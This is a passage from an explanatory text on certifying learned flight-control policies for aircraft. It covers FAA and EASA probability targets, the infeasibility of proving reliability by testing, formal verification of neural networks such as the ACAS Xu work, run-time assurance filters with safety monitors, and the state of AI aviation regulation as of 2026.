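Regulators set numerical targets. For large aeroplanes, the guidance is in *AC 25.1309-1B*, a circular from the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the material accompanying CS 25.1309, the corresponding rule of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both base the acceptable probability of a *failure condition* on how much harm it would do.

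| Severity | Typical effect | Upper limit on average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

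The European term for the last row is "extremely improbable". According to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company that reproduces the guidance, this means the condition is not expected to occur in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. The numbers are aids to engineering judgement.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, 10⁻⁹ comes from an overall objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and dividing the objective equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Because the 100 is an assumption, 10⁻⁹ is best read as an order of magnitude.

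These targets are probabilities, so certification does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong. But they are quite different from the budget in a constrained Markov decision process, because they apply to failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and its occupants that results from failures or errors, such as the loss of all pitch control. A policy that dips below its floor because the training budget allowed it has not failed in this sense, since it is doing what its designers trained it to do. The safety targets make no allowance for that behavior.

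Suppose a policy breaks its limit on one flight in 1,000 and each flight lasts an hour. If every violation were catastrophic, the rate would be a million times the target of one per billion flight hours. Many violations are less serious. An altitude floor, for example, may include a generous margin over the terrain. An engineer therefore has to work out what a violation could lead to before choosing a target, and the same floor might need different targets over the sea and in a mountain valley.

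Under the fail-safe principle behind the European rules, as Sassofia (2024) describes it, designers assume that any single component may fail on any flight, and a single failure must not be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. A filter that relies on one altimeter would not satisfy this principle if a wrong reading could cause the aircraft to fly into the ground, even if the altimeter failed only once in ten billion hours.

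### Why testing cannot reach the target

By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would need more than 340 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) examined this problem for conventional flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and considered possible ways around it.

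A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the falling failure rate as engineers find and repair faults, then extrapolates from it. Butler and Finelli showed that these models still need an impractical amount of testing to support a claim of such high reliability.

Another approach is redundancy. If two separately written programs each failed once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But separate teams can make the same mistake, particularly on the hardest cases. Butler and Finelli point out that confirming independence at such low failure rates would take far too much testing, and experiments with separately written programs gave them further reason to doubt that the failures are independent.

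The argument applies at least as strongly to a learned policy. Two networks trained in the same simulator share its errors, even if their random seeds differ. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous controller could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing.

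For conventional software, regulators rely on *development assurance* rather than billions of test hours. In this controlled process, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, with stricter procedures for more critical functions. Engineers cannot trace requirements to code this way in a neural network, because no particular weight implements "stay above the floor". According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

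### Proofs about a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a range, including all those between the test cases. Take a very small policy for the aircraft descending at 10 degrees and 100 m/s. It commands a load factor of

n = 1 + max(0, 0.05 × (45 − H)),

where H is the height above the floor in metres. For every H between 31 and 35, the quantity after the comma lies between 0.5 and 0.7, so the policy always commands between 1.5 and 1.7 g. Two calculations settle the matter for infinitely many heights.

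Large networks chain together many such units, called ReLUs, and simple interval arithmetic then gives bounds that are too wide. Suppose two units both output the same number x, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but a verifier that tracks only each unit's range would give a range of −1 to 1. An exact verifier can check every combination of the units' two cases, zero and positive, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

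In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to avoid examining most of those combinations. They applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to an intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The networks had been trained to reproduce a large table of advice that engineers had already calculated. One property they checked was that the network advises a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

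Katz and colleagues proved several properties of this kind and found a counterexample to one. A check on a single network took from minutes to about two days, and several checks ran out of time. Newer tools are much faster on these networks, but Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so the worst cases are likely to remain slow.

Showing that the aircraft will miss the intruder requires a proof about the network and the aircraft together. A proof that the network gives the right advice is not enough. One method starts with a box of possible states, bounds the commands the network could give anywhere in the box, and uses the equations of motion to find a new box containing every possible next state. Each step adds some states that the aircraft could never reach, so after many steps the box may be too large to prove anything.

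Checking one step can be easier than checking a whole flight. If the verifier proves that, from every state in a recoverable set, the policy's command keeps the aircraft in the set, the proof covers the whole flight. But the verifier usually has to divide the states into small boxes, and dividing each variable in the 17-variable F-16 model into ten intervals gives 10¹⁷ boxes. Checking them at a million boxes a second would take over 3,000 years. Verifiers can divide some regions more coarsely than others, but this kind of proof is still much more practical with four or five variables than with 17.

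The proof also applies to only one set of weights, so retraining the policy means running the verification again. A policy that keeps learning in flight would change faster than it could be verified.

### Assuring the filter instead

ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, sets out an architecture for aircraft systems that contain a function too complex to assure by the usual methods. The *complex function*, which could be a learned policy, sends its commands to a switch. A *safety monitor* tracks the aircraft and signals when the switch should use a *recovery function* instead. An *input manager* checks the data that the monitor and the recovery function rely on. Engineers assure every part except the complex function to the level that the hazard requires.

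The switching filter described earlier fits this pattern, with the backup controller as the recovery function. This pattern is useful because the parts that need assurance can be small. A pull-up calculation takes a few lines of code, which engineers can trace to requirements in the usual way.

The reliability of the combined system still depends partly on the policy. If the policy needs the filter once in 1,000 hours and the filter fails on one demand in a million, the combined failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Some policies trained with a filter need it ten times an hour. To keep the same failure rate with such a policy, the filter must fail at most once in ten billion demands.

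Both calculations assume that the policy and the filter fail independently, an assumption Butler and Finelli questioned. A faulty altimeter could cause the policy to descend too far and also hide the descent from the filter. If that happened once in a million hours, the combined rate would be at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the target. Giving the policy and the filter separate sensors helps, but two altimeters of the same design may ice up in the same cloud.

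If a proof about the filter is correct, the filter holds the limit on every flight where the proof's assumptions are true. Engineers then need to bound how often those assumptions will be false because of gusts outside the stated range, undetected sensor errors or computer faults. Aviation has long experience of estimating some of these rates, particularly for hardware failures, but nobody has comparable experience of estimating how often a neural network will make a bad decision.

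Hobbs and colleagues studied a planned flight test in which a learned policy would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted leader, and a barrier filter would prevent collisions and enforce a geofence. They looked for the hazards that would remain, using systems theoretic process analysis, a method for finding how each command could be dangerous even when every component works as designed. The following table applies the method's four categories to a filter that enforces an altitude floor.

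| How a command can be unsafe | Example for a pull-up |
|---|---|
| Given in the wrong situation | Another aircraft is directly above |
| Not given when needed | The altimeter reads too high |
| Given for too long or too short a time | The pull-up stops while the aircraft is still descending |
| Given too early or too late | The computer finishes its calculation after the last safe moment |

All of these examples except the altimeter error can happen when every component is working. In the first example, the filter could always enforce its proven limit and still cause a collision, because nobody gave it a limit on the distance to other aircraft.

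The planned test had further protections. The test aircraft has its own monitor, which switches off the experimental controls if the aircraft leaves a restricted envelope, and a safety pilot can take over at any time. The test was to take place by day, in good visibility, within a set altitude band and away from other traffic. Early runs could use a simulated leader, so that a mistake would not cause a real collision. These precautions make the test safer but narrow the claim it can support. The monitor also disconnects the filter along with the policy, so a pilot who takes over near the floor or the geofence has to keep the aircraft within that limit without the filter's help.

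### Where regulators stand

EASA published its first proposed requirements for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes the proposal as technical guidance on trustworthiness, in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal sets general standards for AI that assists or cooperates with people. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation.

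EASA's technical guidance is further along than its rules. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper on AI (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) described the evidence it expects. An applicant has to state the conditions in which the system will operate, show that it performs safely and reliably within them, and link this evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment. The tests should include abnormal and edge cases, and monitoring should continue after the system enters service. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, which matters for any design that relies on a pilot to take over from a policy at the last moment.

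The FAA has no equivalent proposal for large aeroplanes. Its *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (30 March 2026) classes AI and machine learning as an emerging technology, which it defines as having "no standards or guidance in place yet". Applicants must contact the FAA, which may write a project-specific issue paper explaining how to show compliance.

In its 2024 roadmap, as summarised by Airways, the FAA favours introducing AI gradually and learning from experience in service. It also distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in operation. Gradual introduction is sensible, but ten million flight hours without a failure would still leave an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 300 times the target for catastrophic conditions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report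 in the U.S. Department of Transportation's repository, assessed run-time assurance among other methods and recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write guidance on developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. The guidance will appear as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target date. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December.

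Even that edition may not fully cover learned flight controllers. The committee plans a separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps that ED-324 leaves, with a target date of 30 June 2027. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method of building safety arguments about machine learning for use with reinforcement learning, and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision. For now, a company that wants a learned policy to fly an airliner has to agree with its regulator, project by project, on what would count as evidence.
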